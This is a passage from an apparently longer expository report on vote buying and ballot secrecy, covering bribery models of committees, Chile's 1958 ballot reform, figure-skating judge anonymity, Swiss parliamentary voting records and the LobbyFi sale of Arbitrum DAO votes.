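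The method works for a committee of any size and any voting rule except unanimity. Under unanimity every yes vote is pivotal, so the developer would have to pay all three neighbours in full. Under the other rules, talking it over does not help the neighbours in the model, because even after they all agree to vote no, each can still gain a penny by voting yes.

Real neighbours would probably not break a promise for a penny. Dal Bó allows for this by adding a cost of voting yes that a member bears whatever the result, such as a bad conscience or the anger of constituents. This cost is like c in the smallest-bribe condition. If it is $2 for each neighbour, the developer must pay about $6 in total. A buyer who can see the votes therefore has to compensate members for the discomfort of voting yes, but not for the harm the decision does.

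If the votes are secret, the developer can make the bribe depend only on the result. Again leaving conscience aside, the cheapest approach is to promise two of the neighbours slightly more than $10 each if the sale goes through. Both then want it to go through, and secrecy has raised the developer's total price from three cents to about $20. A buyer who can see the votes but can offer only a flat sum for each yes would also have to spend $20 to be sure of the result. Dal Bó found complicated promises based on the number of yes votes that could bring the price back down, but they are fragile and the buyer would have to announce them publicly.

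The higher price also depends on voters believing that their votes are secret. Ascencio and Chang argue in *Does Vote Buying Undermine Confidence in Ballot Secrecy?* that offering a bribe can weaken that belief, because it suggests that the politician can check how people voted.

Dal Bó's model assumes a single buyer. Costless capture disappears if a second buyer bids for the opposite result, but it can survive if entering the contest costs even a little. The committee can also protect itself by agreeing in advance to fine anyone who votes yes, and Dal Bó suggests that disciplined political parties partly provide this kind of protection. Such an agreement is coordination among deciders, but it isn't collusion in the sense used here because it serves the committee's purpose. Another defence is to let members switch to a unanimity rule after they hear the offers. If any one neighbour can demand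 the switch, the developer has to compensate all three in full, but every neighbour can then veto any proposal, including good ones.

### Whether a larger panel costs more to buy

Models disagree about whether adding deciders protects against bribery. Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016), in *A Capture Theory of Committees*, argue that committees may exist partly because they raise the cost of outside influence, so it can be worth adding members who bring no new information. Newman, in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, reaches the opposite conclusion about blockchains. A small miner has only a slight effect on whether an attack succeeds and bears little of the damage, so it will join for a small bribe.

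Dal Bó's model helps explain how both can be right. A buyer who can pay only for the result has to compensate a majority. If each member would lose $10, buying a panel of nine therefore costs $50, compared with $20 for a panel of three and $10 for a single member. If the buyer can pay extra for pivotal votes, the panel of nine costs nine cents. So adding members to a panel may protect it well if their votes are hidden, but hardly at all if they are visible.

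The price falls in between when the buyer pays a flat sum per vote and does not know how much each member dislikes the proposal. In a three-member example from *Buying voters* (2024), that dislike is measured as a loss between 0 and 1. A small bribe can lead to several results, depending on what members expect. Those who expect the others to refuse may refuse too, since their own votes might be decisive, while those who expect the others to accept may as well take the money, since their own votes will not matter. To be sure of the result, the buyer must offer each member more than 8/27, or about 0.89 in total. Buying a single decider with certainty would cost slightly more, since that person's loss might be as high as 1.

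### When openness helps the institution

Bribery aside, the people a committee serves want to know how its members voted so that they can remove those who vote badly. In a 2004 draft, Dal Bó compares public and secret voting on a three-member committee whose constituents recognise a bad decision when they see one. They replace the members who voted for it if votes are public, but replace the whole committee if votes are secret, because they cannot tell who was responsible. The prices below follow from the draft's formulas.

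| Loss to each member if the proposal passes | Value of keeping the seat | Price with public votes | Price with secret votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | almost 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 80 | 80 |

In this model, a committee is never more expensive to buy under public voting than under secret voting. The price is the same when members value their seats at more than twice the harm that the decision would do them. Public voting then has an advantage, because constituents can tell who took the bribe and keep the honest members, so the committee should improve over time. Dal Bó concludes that votes should stay secret unless constituents are well informed and put strong pressure on members. Secret voting is worse than public voting if the buyer can check the votes but constituents cannot.

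The draft applies this rule to central banks. Votes were secret at the Bundesbank and the European Central Bank, where members represented regions or countries and might have come under the wrong kind of pressure. Votes were public at the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the Federal Reserve. This pattern fits the rule, but five banks are too few to test it well.

*A Theory of Voting Patterns and Performance in Private and Public Committees* (Seidmann, 2009) makes a firmer case for secrecy. In its model, committee members care about both the decision and rewards from outsiders who want their interests represented. If there are only two options, or the outsiders are in symmetric positions, a private committee serves the organisation's goals better than a public committee or a single member chosen at random. Symmetric outsiders do best when the committee is public.

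Seidmann's model also predicts that dissenters on a private committee vote for an option that is better for the organisation than the one with the most votes, while dissenters on a public committee vote for a worse one. A lone objector on a public committee would therefore be more likely to be serving an outsider than the organisation. The prediction assumes that outsiders can reward committee members, and would be a poor guide where no one is offering rewards.

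### What a further signal is worth

The usual economic argument for openness comes from *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979). Holmstrom considers an employer who cannot see how hard someone works and can base pay only on the outcome, which also depends on luck. In one example, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. With the numbers Holmstrom chose, the repairman puts in half the effort the employer would ask for if they could watch him. The employer could get more effort by tying pay more closely to the outcome, but the repairman dislikes risk and would want extra pay for bearing it.

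Any further evidence about the work, however imperfect, can make both of them better off. The condition is that it must add something to what the outcome already reveals. If x is the outcome, y the extra signal and a the action, the signal is worthless when the probability of seeing both can be written as

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a).

The action appears only in the part that depends on x, so someone who knows x learns nothing more about the action from y. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

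A vote buyer also pays for an action that may be hidden, so the principle gives a rough test of which records would help the buyer. In the earlier example of a panel of three, the other two members are equally likely to vote either way. A buyer who sees only the result must promise the member 20 for a yes result to overcome a cost of 10. If the member complies, the buyer pays three times in four, or 15 on average. If the panel also publishes the number of yes votes, the buyer can instead promise 40 for a unanimous yes, which cannot happen if the member votes no. The buyer then pays one time in four, or 10 on average, so publishing the count makes the bribe a third cheaper. Publishing the time of the meeting would not change the price unless the time depended on how the member voted.

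The principle needs adjusting for a buyer who cannot impose fines. *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that an informative signal may have no value when limits on pay prevent its use. In the panel example, a unanimous no proves that the member defied the buyer. This proof is useless to the buyer, who would already pay nothing after a rejection and cannot take money back. A coercer could use it to decide whether to punish the member.

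### Seeing what was done and seeing how it turned out

Holmstrom's result assumes that the employer can write a contract that ties pay to the evidence. Often, though, a decider works mainly for reputation. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that seeing such a decider's actions can make decisions worse, even with no buyer involved.

Prat's numerical example is abstract, but it could describe an inspector who must decide whether a part is faulty. Half of all parts are faulty, and half of all inspectors are able. An able inspector recognises every faulty part but can only guess about sound ones, and a poor inspector always guesses. Inspectors do not know which kind they are, and want the employer to think they are able. If they all report honestly and the employer later learns the truth about each part, the employer should draw these conclusions:

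| Report and truth | Chance that the inspector is able |
|---|---|
| Called faulty, was faulty | 2/3 |
| Called faulty, was sound | 1/2 |
| Called sound, was sound | 1/2 |
| Called sound, was faulty | 0 |

Calling a part faulty is at least as good for an inspector's reputation as calling it sound, whether or not the part is faulty. Inspectors therefore stop reporting honestly and might, for example, call every part faulty. They are then right half the time, and the employer learns nothing about which inspectors are able.

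Now suppose the employer learns only whether the inspector was right. Being right raises the employer's estimate of the inspector's ability to 3/5, and being wrong lowers it to 2/5. The inspector therefore does best by reporting honestly, since that gives the highest chance of being right. Decisions are then right five times in eight, and the employer also learns something about the inspector's ability.

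Seeing the action does not always do this damage. If able inspectors could also recognise at least three-quarters of the sound parts, inspectors would still report honestly when the employer saw everything, and the employer would learn more. Seeing the consequences helps in either case, because inspectors who try to look clever are more likely to be caught. Prat finds that an institution can safely be more open about actions when their consequences come to light more often.

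This suggests that institutions should not reveal a decision before people can judge its results. Prat notes that more than thirty countries with open-government codes allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding, and that Sweden withholds working papers until it has carried out the decision. Prat also cites a finding that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though professional investors monitored them more closely. Those investors chose funds after hearing about the managers' strategies, while mutual fund investors mostly looked at returns. The finding fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

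Prat separates this argument for secrecy from the more familiar one, that outsiders might misuse the information. The two concerns can require different remedies. Publishing each member's vote only after the results are known would reduce the temptation to vote for show, but a buyer willing to wait could still put the bribe in a blockchain contract that pays out when the votes become public.

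## What happened when votes were hidden or revealed

The economic models support secrecy under some conditions and openness under others. Institutions have occasionally switched from one to the other, and researchers have compared their decisions before and after. This comparison is weak by itself because other things change at the same time, so the better studies also follow a group that the switch should have affected less, such as a second chamber of the same parliament. Social scientists call this kind of study a natural experiment.

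### Chile's landlords lose their workers' votes

Before 1958, each Chilean party issued its own ballot papers, and voters had to ask for their chosen party's paper. Landlords often gave their workers the papers of the landlords' preferred party and took the workers to the polls. A law of 31 May 1958 replaced the party papers with a single official ballot that listed every party's candidates.

The landlords' hold was strongest over the inquilinos, permanent workers who lived on the estate under arrangements often passed from parent to child. Baland and Robinson's *Land and Power* compares municipalities with many inquilinos to those with few. If landlords controlled these workers' votes, right-wing parties should have done unusually well in municipalities with many inquilinos before the reform, and lost that extra support afterwards. The new ballot should have mattered less where there were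 few inquilinos, so the change there gives an idea of how the right would have done without it.

Baland and Robinson matched election results with farm censuses for 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities and compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965. The right's share of the vote fell by 16.2 percentage points in the half of these municipalities with fewer inquilinos and by 30.3 points in the half with more. The 14.1-point difference is a rough estimate of how much support the right lost because landlords could no longer check votes. In the province of Colchagua, the right's share fell from 70.2% to 22.5%.

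Another regression compared each municipality with itself over time. In 1957, the right's vote share was about 6 points higher in municipalities where the ratio of inquilinos to voters was 14 points higher. By 1965 this difference had disappeared, and inquilinos no longer seemed to vote differently from other farm workers. Large farms did not have the same effect unless they had inquilinos. This fits the theory, because the owner of a cattle ranch with few resident workers has few votes to control.

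The evidence is weakest on who was voting. The number of registered voters rose sharply between the two elections, and nobody recorded their occupations. If most of the new voters were not inquilinos, they could have diluted the inquilinos' influence even if landlords' control over their workers had not weakened. Baland and Robinson tried six assumptions about who had registered. The main estimates had the same sign under all six, but some were not statistically significant, especially when each province could have its own trend.

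The effect was also slow to appear, and in the 1961 election it was smaller and often not statistically significant. Baland and Robinson had expected politics to take time to adjust, but the delay makes it harder to rule out other causes. One possible cause is the rise of the Christian Democratic Party, which formed in 1957, appealed strongly to rural voters and gained much of the support that the right lost. The two explanations are compatible, since a worker whose landlord handed out the ballot papers could not easily vote for a new party.

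### The price of land with votes attached

Owning more land meant employing more workers, so a landlord who controlled his workers' votes had an extra reason to buy land. *The Political Value of Land* (Baland and Robinson, 2012) looked for this effect in land prices and found that the secret ballot lowered them by about 26% in the areas where landlords had the strongest hold over their workers.

An earlier version of the study, Baland and Robinson (2011), used 1,117 advertisements for farms of more than 50 hectares in the newspaper *El Mercurio* between August 1956 and December 1960. The average inflation-adjusted asking price fell by 36% after the reform, from 171,000 to 109,000 pesos per hectare. Many things could have caused a general fall, so the comparison between provinces is more informative. Land in provinces with more inquilinos had been more expensive before the reform and lost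 more of its value afterward. Apart from this, the reform had no clear effect on prices. In a province with an average share of inquilinos (about 12% of the farm workforce), Baland and Robinson attributed a price fall of about a quarter to the loss of controllable votes.

That is a large share of a farm's value, so they checked it against what parties had once paid for votes in the cities. Around 1915, some candidates even advertised that they would pay more than their rivals. A price of 40 to 100 pesos then corresponded to between 3,336 and 8,340 pesos in 1957, or 95 to 238 days' work at the minimum farm wage. Chile held about 0.54 elections a year, so permanent control of a vote with price V, at interest rate r, is worth

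0.54 × V / r.

At 5% interest, this is about eleven times the price of a single vote. On a large estate, the inquilinos' votes alone would have been worth 4% to 13% of the farm's value. That share would double if the landlord also controlled their spouses' votes, and it would be 10% to 41% if he controlled the votes of every worker on the estate. The estimate from land prices is therefore plausible but rather high. Baland and Robinson think the old vote prices understate the benefits to landlords, who also gained public office, prestige and influence over labour policy.

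The advertisements give asking prices, which may differ from what buyers paid. Owners might also have lowered their prices for fear that a left-wing government would seize their land, but a conservative won the presidency in 1958, share prices rose slightly afterwards, and until a 1967 law owners had little reason to fear losing a farm merely because it was large. That law did not single out the provinces with many inquilinos. Lower inflation after 1958 may have made land less attractive as a store of wealth, but this should have reduced prices everywhere.

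The two Chilean studies measured the power of employers and did not observe anyone buying a vote, so they are better evidence about coercion than about bribery. But the fall in land prices suggests that landowners expected the new ballot to stop them from checking votes.

### What a secret ballot leaves visible

A secret ballot hides how people vote but not whether they vote. Cox and Kousser (1981), in *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, studied New York's turnout from 1870 to 1916 and systematically reviewed newspaper stories about its elections. Around the time the state adopted the secret ballot, the stories mentioned less vote buying and more payments to people to stay at home. Party workers could check whether people had stayed away by watching the polling station.

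In the smallest-bribe condition, the gap between q₁ and q₀ had shrunk for a vote but was still close to one for an abstention. An abstention is worth less to the buyer because keeping an opponent at home changes the margin by one vote, while persuading that opponent to switch sides changes it by two. Secrecy therefore halved the most a successful bribe could change the margin, even where it did not stop the bribery. The newspapers are imperfect evidence, since reporters may have started looking for a different kind of corruption once the law changed.

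Heckelman (1995), in *The Effect of the Secret Ballot on Voter Turnout Rates*, estimated that the secret ballot lowered turnout by seven percentage points, after allowing for other changes in election law. On this account, many people had voted because a party paid them, and some stopped voting when parties could no longer verify the votes and stopped paying. The newspapers Cox and Kousser studied instead describe people who were paid to stay away. Both explanations predict lower turnout, so turnout figures alone cannot show which was more common.

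Drops in turnout may not be a good measure of vote buying. *Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* (2015) compares two kinds of secret ballot in elections for governor between 1870 and 1910. "Office bloc" ballots grouped candidates by office, and "party column" ballots grouped them by party. Turnout fell significantly in states that adopted office bloc ballots but not in those that adopted party column ballots. Both kinds hid the vote, so if the end of vote buying had caused the fall, turnout should have dropped under both. Office bloc ballots may simply have been harder to use, particularly for people who read poorly. This is a serious objection to the seven-point estimate, but it does not show that vote buying continued.

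*From Open to Secret Ballot*, which covers Western Europe and the American states, argues that rising incomes, education and the growth of cities had undermined vote markets and led to the adoption of the secret ballot. If so, some of the decline in vote buying would have happened without the secret ballot. Vote buying also may not have been common everywhere beforehand. The University of Virginia's *Vote buying in nineteenth century US elections* looked at elections in Alexandria and Newport, found no allegations of bribery in newspapers or court papers afterwards, and concluded that vote buying was "not proven".

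Teorell and Kuo, in *Illicit Tactics as Substitutes*, measured fraud more directly in elections to the US House of Representatives from 1860 to 1930. They found that the secret ballot reduced vote buying and intimidation but increased registration and ballot fraud. People who could no longer check on voters found other ways to cheat. This is a practical reason to combine secret votes with a count that anyone can check.

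Callen and Long's *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* reports an experiment at 471 polling centres during Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary elections, where corrupt officials sold votes to candidates. A photographic check of the counts led to 25% fewer recorded votes for the candidate most likely to be buying them, and about 60% less theft of election materials. Because the officials were the sellers, evidence about totals could expose them without revealing anyone's ballot.

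Parties can also use vote totals to monitor their local brokers. Political machines often pay their own supporters to vote, which still works under the secret ballot because, as *The Machine Works* points out, attendance at the polls is easy to monitor. But parties make these payments through brokers, who may take the money and do very little. In Mexico, precincts with more polling stations give parties more detailed results, and so more information about each broker. According to Political Science Now's *How Turnout Buying Depends Upon the Party's Capacity to Monitor Brokers*, where parties could monitor brokers better, turnout rose, and so did votes for two major parties, the PAN and the PRI.

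### Figure skating hides the judges' marks

Until 2002, major figure skating championships normally had nine judges, and the majority's ranking prevailed. Five judges who placed a skater first could outvote four who placed that skater last, so anyone fixing a result needed only five. At the 1998 Olympics, one judge taped another saying how he planned to rank the skaters.

A single vote decided the pairs event at the 2002 Olympics. According to EBSCO's *French Judge Admits Favoring Russian Figure Skaters*, the judges from Russia, China, Poland, Ukraine and France placed a Russian pair first, and those from the United States, Canada, Germany and Japan preferred a Canadian pair. The French judge said her national federation had pressured her to support the Russians. In return, a French couple was to receive a vote in ice dancing. She later withdrew the statement. Trading one vote for another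 in this way would be collusion.

The International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport, responded by hiding which judge had given which mark. According to Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, the ISU reasoned that a judge under pressure could then agree to a deal and secretly break it, which resembles the argument for the secret ballot. The ISU also enlarged the panels at major championships from nine judges to fourteen and dropped some marks at random, so that colluding judges needed a larger group to be certain of a result. The American skating association objected that outsiders could no longer monitor the judges, and it kept publishing judges' names at its own national competitions.

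The reform was close to what Seidmann's model recommends for a committee whose members expect rewards from outsiders. But it also removed the usual way to measure bias, which is to compare one judge's marks with those of the others. Zitzewitz got around this by using the fact that skaters compete many times, sometimes with a judge from their own country on the panel and sometimes without. The difference in their marks between the two situations is the compatriot-judge effect, b in the equation

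s = b·j + a + n + e.

Here s is the skater's mark, and j is 1 if the panel includes a judge from the skater's country and 0 otherwise. The skater's usual standard is a, n is how generous the marking was in that round, and e is whatever remains unexplained. Zitzewitz also allowed for skaters doing better in or near their own countries.

This method is useful even when the names are public, because a simple comparison of the compatriot with the rest of the panel would count any trading partners' marks as impartial. Before the reform, a skater with a compatriot on the panel also received higher marks from the other judges, which is the pattern vote trading would produce. The compatriot's mark rose about three times as much as each colleague's, but there were so many colleagues that they accounted for 70% to 75% of the total advantage.

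### Why secrecy did not remove the bias

The compatriot-judge effect should have fallen if anonymity worked as the ISU hoped. Zitzewitz found that it rose by about 20% from the 16 events studied before the reform to the next 23, which kept the old scale but hid judges' names. The rise was not statistically significant, so the effect may not have changed. The lack of a fall is more surprising because larger panels should have diluted one compatriot's influence. A new scoring system gave judges less discretion from the 2003–04 season, yet the effect was again slightly larger over another 107 events.

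The results do not suggest that skaters perform better in front of a judge from their own country. The makeup of the panel affected only the marks that reflected judges' opinions, not those that came from a formula or from obvious faults such as falls. *Patriotic bias in sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) considers whether judges and athletes from the same country have absorbed the same ideas about the sport. Zitzewitz doubts that shared taste explains much of the effect in skating. The effect was nearly as large for technical execution as for artistic matters, and shared taste does not explain why judges from other countries would change their marks.

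The main weakness of the evidence is that the compatriot-judge effect combines favouritism with vote trading. Under anonymity, judges may have traded fewer votes because they could not confirm that a partner had voted as agreed, but favoured skaters from their own country more because the public could not catch them. Zitzewitz looked for signs of this shift. If one loyal judge now accounted for most of the advantage, panels with a compatriot judge should have given a single unusually high mark. Instead, the marks became more spread out in general.

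There were also signs that judges continued to trade votes, even without a public record of how each judge had voted. Under the new scoring system, a skater gained 0.390 points from having a compatriot on their own panel, and 0.094 from having one on the panel for a different discipline at the same event. The second figure is small, but it is what one would expect from the kind of exchange alleged in 2002, in which a vote in pairs skating was traded for a vote in ice dancing.

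Judges and federations that traded votes may not have needed to see who gave each mark. The ISU still published the marks without names, and on a small panel these can reveal a broken agreement. If five judges have promised to place a skater first and only four first places appear, all five know that someone broke the promise. Judges and federations also deal with one another repeatedly, so even a doubtful partner may be worth keeping. And a national federation has less need to check its judge's marks if it has picked a judge it can rely on. In earlier work, Zitzewitz found that skating federations tended to select judges with a record of strong bias towards their own country, while in ski jumping a central body selected the judges with the least bias. The ISU continued to let federations select skating judges.

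Outsiders had no such advantages. The ISU promised to monitor the judges itself, but Zitzewitz concludes that its monitoring did not make up for the loss of public scrutiny. Anyone can analyse public marks, and analysts can correct one another's mistakes. If only one organisation can see the evidence, it might ignore what it finds, or care more about its reputation than about stopping corruption.

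The study offers little support for the idea that hiding the judges' names made the competition fairer. But it cannot show that anonymity made judging worse, because several rules changed at once and Zitzewitz had no comparable sport that kept its old rules throughout. It also cannot show which marks were correct, since a judge from the competitor's own country might sometimes be offsetting the prejudice of other judges.

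### The names come back

At the 2014 Olympics, South Korea complained about the women's event, in which a Russian skater won gold. Bustle's *Are Figure Skating Judges Biased?* reports that one of the judges was married to an official of the Russian skating federation. The ISU rejected the complaint. Critics had warned since 2002 that anonymity would protect biased judges, and the dispute strengthened their case for public marks. The ISU voted to restore the judges' names before the 2016–17 season.

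Favouritism continued after the judges' names returned, but journalists could again compare individual judges. Using the newly public marks, BuzzFeed News (2018) calculated that judges gave skaters from their own country a boost of 3.4 points at 17 high-level competitions between October 2016 and December 2017. At the 2018 Olympics, the boost was 3.9 points and may have changed the final standings in at least two cases. These figures are not comparable with Zitzewitz's, which measure the effect of a compatriot on the whole panel's marks, so they do not show whether bias rose or fell when the names returned.

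Some of this bias may persist whether votes are secret or public. The University of Amsterdam's *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022) reports an advantage of at least 0.3 style points for athletes with a compatriot on the jury, enough to change almost 20% of final rankings. The researchers thought judges were unable to suppress their bias, and proposed that they not mark athletes from their own country. This rule would deal with simple favouritism without anyone having to detect it, though two judges could still trade votes.

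### Swiss legislators on the record

Switzerland's upper house instead made its members' votes easier to check. Its 46 members used to vote by a show of hands, until a series of embarrassing counting errors led them to adopt electronic voting in spring 2014. The parliament also began to publish how each member voted in several kinds of vote, including the final vote on each bill. The earlier votes had not been secret, since videos of the sessions were online, but finding out how someone had voted took a lot of time.

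*Transparency in Parliamentary Voting* (Benesch, Bütler and Hofer, 2018) compares the upper house with the lower house, which had published every member's votes since 2007. Both houses hold their final vote on a bill on the same day and on the same text. The researchers watched the old videos to recover the upper house's earlier votes, and assembled about 68,000 individual decisions on 298 bills. They then measured how often members of each house voted against their party's majority.

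Under the show of hands, the upper house's rate of dissent was 5.8 percentage points above the lower house's. After the change, this gap shrank by 1.9 points, which is about a fifth of the upper house's earlier rate of dissent, or roughly one more member voting with their party on each bill. This estimate is statistically weak. Reporters were already watching closely in the winter session of 2012 after a counting error, and if that session counts as transparent, the estimate rises to 2.9 points and is statistically stronger.

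Members seem to have moved towards their parties rather than their voters. Retiring members did not change, while those standing again became 2.7 points less likely to dissent. Members with safe seats changed the most, but if voters had wanted more party discipline, the largest change should have been among members in close races. Most cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states, have two members in the upper house, usually from different parties. When their parties disagreed on a bill, the two became 22.6 points less likely to vote the same way. Benesch and colleagues see this as a loss for voters, arguing that two members who agree across party lines are usually serving their canton.

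A party has some legitimate claim on its members' votes, so it is not strictly a buyer. But it can reward and punish members, and it uses a record of their votes for the same purpose a buyer would. The study follows the reform's effects only to the end of that parliamentary term, less than two years later. The press had been slow to use the new information, and voters might make more use of it in time. The study covers only final votes, and since only about 1% of bills fail at that stage, members could follow the party without affecting the result. The electronic system also displayed every vote on a board in the chamber, which made members more visible to their colleagues as well as to the public, although the researchers found that this did not explain the change.

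### Outside buyers and inside deals

Secrecy worked best in elections, where a buyer or landlord had to stay outside the polling booth and each ballot went into a box with many others. It also did little to reduce accountability, because ordinary voters do not have to justify their choices to anybody. Skating judges and legislators, however, decide on behalf of other people, who need some way to find out whether those decisions are being made properly.

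The skating panels were also much smaller than an electorate, and the people making the deals were mostly insiders. A judge could buy a vote in one event and sell one in the next. Hiding the judges' names from everyone hindered outsiders analyzing the scores more than it hindered colleagues who had known each other for years. An AI oversight panel would also be small, decide repeatedly and answer to others. But the comparison is limited, because copies of a model need not have friendships, careers or national federations.

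Zitzewitz suggests that organisations worried about insiders should publish more, in a form that is easier to use. When records are hard to obtain, the people who obtain them are likely to be those with the most at stake. A ready-made file of skating marks would help outside analysts a great deal but give vote traders no new information. The Swiss reform is a reason not to rely on this too heavily. It made records easy for everyone to obtain, but the parties, which could already reward and punish, seem to have benefited before the voters did.

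## Vote markets and what published tallies reveal

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is run by votes recorded on a blockchain, usually with one vote for each token a member holds. According to *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023), DAO treasuries hold more than $17 billion in total. Most DAOs publish each ballot beside the address that cast it, so someone who buys a vote can check how it was cast without the seller's help.

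People buy these votes openly. Holders of Curve's token, for example, vote on where the exchange sends newly issued tokens, and projects that want those tokens pay for votes. Breckenridge and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $250 million for this market. LobbyFi, a newer service, sells votes on the general business of several DAOs, including appointments.

DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* explains how LobbyFi works. Token holders delegate their votes to LobbyFi to earn income and can take the votes back at any time. For each proposal, LobbyFi offers the combined votes at a fixed price. It can also hold an auction, in which people who want the same result pool their bids and the largest pool wins. LobbyFi then casts the votes as the winner wishes, or abstains if nobody bids enough. Its staff set the prices and can refuse to sell votes on a proposal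 they consider harmful, in which case they vote against it.

### The sale of 19.3 million votes

Arbitrum is a network built on Ethereum, and holders of its ARB token govern it through a DAO. From 27 March to 3 April 2025, they voted to elect three of twelve candidates to a committee that would oversee OpCo, a new company set up to handle the DAO's operations.

LobbyFi valued a seat at about 66 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, counting 47 ETH in salary over twelve months and a bonus of 100,000 ARB. It offered its votes for 5 ETH, or by auction starting at 0.5 ETH. The Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, reported in *DAO Discussion*, a thread on the DAO's forum, that a user called hitmonlee.eth paid the 5 ETH (about $10,000) for 19.3 million votes and that LobbyFi cast them all for one candidate, Joseph Schiarizzi. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million,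 so the buyer paid about 0.15% of their value for the votes.

The price of 5 ETH was high by LobbyFi's standards. Someone had bought 20.1 million votes on an earlier proposal for 0.0652 ETH, less than $150. According to DefiLlama, LobbyFi's staff have said they usually charge about 1% of what a proposal's beneficiary stands to gain. Here, the price was nearly 8% of the value of the seat. Schiarizzi said he had not asked for the votes. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* quotes him calling vote buying "underpriced and risky".

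Some news reports got the result wrong. CryptoSlate wrote that the vote had decided a new member of the committee, and blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025) wrote that the purchase had helped secure Schiarizzi a seat. Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo*, which gives the final count, puts him fourth:

| Candidate | Votes (millions) | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
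| Patrick McCorry | 54.59 | 26.6% | Won a seat |
| A.J. Warner | 50.21 | 24.4% | Won a seat |
| Frisson | 40.74 | 19.8% | Won a seat |
| Joseph Schiarizzi | 26.31 | 12.8% | Lost |
| Pedro Breuer | 12.30 | 6.0% | Lost |
| Seven others together | 21.39 | 10.4% | Lost |

Without the bought votes, Schiarizzi would have had about 7 million and finished sixth. The blocmates report dates the purchase to 6 April, three days after voting ended, but delegates were discussing it on the forum while the vote was open.

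### Why encrypted ballots did not stop the sale

The DAO held the election on Snapshot, a voting website, using a setting that encrypts ballots while voting is open. Schiarizzi wrote afterwards that neither he nor anyone else could verify that the votes had gone to him. He knew only because hitmonlee.eth had told him. Even so, the buyer had been willing to pay more than LobbyFi usually asked.

The sale worked because the token holders had delegated their votes to LobbyFi, which cast the whole block itself. About 98% of the block came from a single wallet, whose owner did not have to promise to vote a certain way and then keep that promise in private.

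The buyer still had to trust LobbyFi, but LobbyFi wanted to sell votes again and had published the purchase as a vote for option 8, Schiarizzi's place on the ballot. Cheating would also have been hard to hide for long. Breckenridge and colleagues explain that Snapshot's encryption is temporary and that the site reveals each address's choice when voting ends. The encryption stops voters from following the running totals, but a buyer who can wait a week can still check how the purchased votes were cast.

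Permanent encryption would have removed that receipt without preventing the sale. Hiding ballots helps voters who keep control of their votes and want to deceive a buyer, but a buyer who has been handed control does not need proof. Even MACI's secret key changes would not help, because a holder who openly delegates to a broker does not want to lock the broker out.

Renting votes also let the buyer gain voting power after voting had opened. Buying more ARB at that point would not have worked, because Snapshot fixes each voter's weight when voting opens. One forum member thought it unfair that LobbyFi's customers could get around this rule while ordinary holders could not.

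### The argument over open sales

The Foundation waited until the election was over before asking the DAO whether to allow vote buying. It was not convinced that the practice led to better decisions, and it worried that saying nothing would encourage more of it. A service that kept attracting votes might eventually hold enough to pass any proposal. If the decision were its own, the Foundation would discourage vote buying and penalise it where the evidence was indisputable. It also suggested that the DAO could disqualify bought votes by leaving them out of Snapshot counts and by sending approved money through a trusted group that could return it. Disqualifying votes on technical upgrades would be harder, because only a veto by Arbitrum's Security Council during an eight-day delay could stop an upgrade.

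Most of those who replied opposed a ban, mainly because they thought nobody could enforce it. Anyone could privately give $10,000 to a large delegate, they argued, and LobbyFi could move to another wallet. They preferred a market they could watch. Some also asked why renting votes should be worse than buying tokens to vote with. Another forum member replied that a renter can influence the network without a matching stake in it. If a bad decision lowers the price of ARB, the owners lose money and the renter does not.

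The wallet's owner did have such a stake, and sold anyway. The founder of a company that makes voting software for DAOs guessed that the owner wanted income from idle tokens and trusted the Security Council to stop anything dangerous. The economic models suggest that the owner also gave up little by selling, because LobbyFi's block was about 9% of the votes cast and was unlikely to decide the result.

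Supporters of open sales also argued that publicity had let other delegates respond. Entropy's *OpCo*, a forum thread in which delegates explained their votes, contains some evidence for this. SEEDgov, a group that votes on behalf of token holders, wrote during the election that the purchase had changed its goal from choosing the best-qualified people to getting suitable candidates past 20 million votes. It therefore divided its votes among only three candidates, and it believed that most delegates were doing the same.

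This shows that some delegates responded, but not that their response decided the election. At least one small delegation had a different reason for putting all its votes on one candidate. It expected Warner to win and the Foundation to be represented regardless, and wanted to influence the remaining choice. SEEDgov gave half its votes to Breuer, who came fifth. Frisson beat Schiarizzi to the last seat by 14.4 million votes, and nobody knows how many of those would have gone elsewhere if the sale had been private.

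Delegates who wanted to coordinate had to say how they were voting, which partly defeated the encryption. Entropy, which was running the election, announced its three choices while voting was still open, and all three won. One delegate complained that the announcement was not neutral.

An open market helps defenders only if the seller chooses to be open and leaves them time to act. This came up again in an election to the DAO's Security Council, whose twelve members can make emergency changes to the network. A security firm, blockful, bought LobbyFi's votes for 1.4 ETH to demonstrate the risk, and said so within minutes. blockful's *Governance Security* records the argument that followed. According to Entropy, delegates who had not yet used all their votes pushed the firm out of the top six places, and it did not win a seat. Entropy accused blockful of creating the emergency it now wanted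 to study. Another participant pointed out that a real attacker might give no warning. Voters could not change a vote once cast, so if an attacker had bought votes near the end, fewer people could have responded.

Later proposals mostly tried to limit the effect of bought votes. For its 2026 council elections, the DAO's gaming venture, AGV, proposed a second vote on any candidate who would have lost without bought votes. This rule would not have applied to Schiarizzi, who lost despite them. A proposal further down the *DAO Discussion* thread would cap the votes a holder could give one candidate, perhaps at 10 million, and move the rest to the holder's other choices. A large holder might avoid the cap by splitting tokens among several addresses. Many delegates wanted to pay holders for staking ARB so that they would have less reason to rent out their votes, but one objected that some holders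 would do both.

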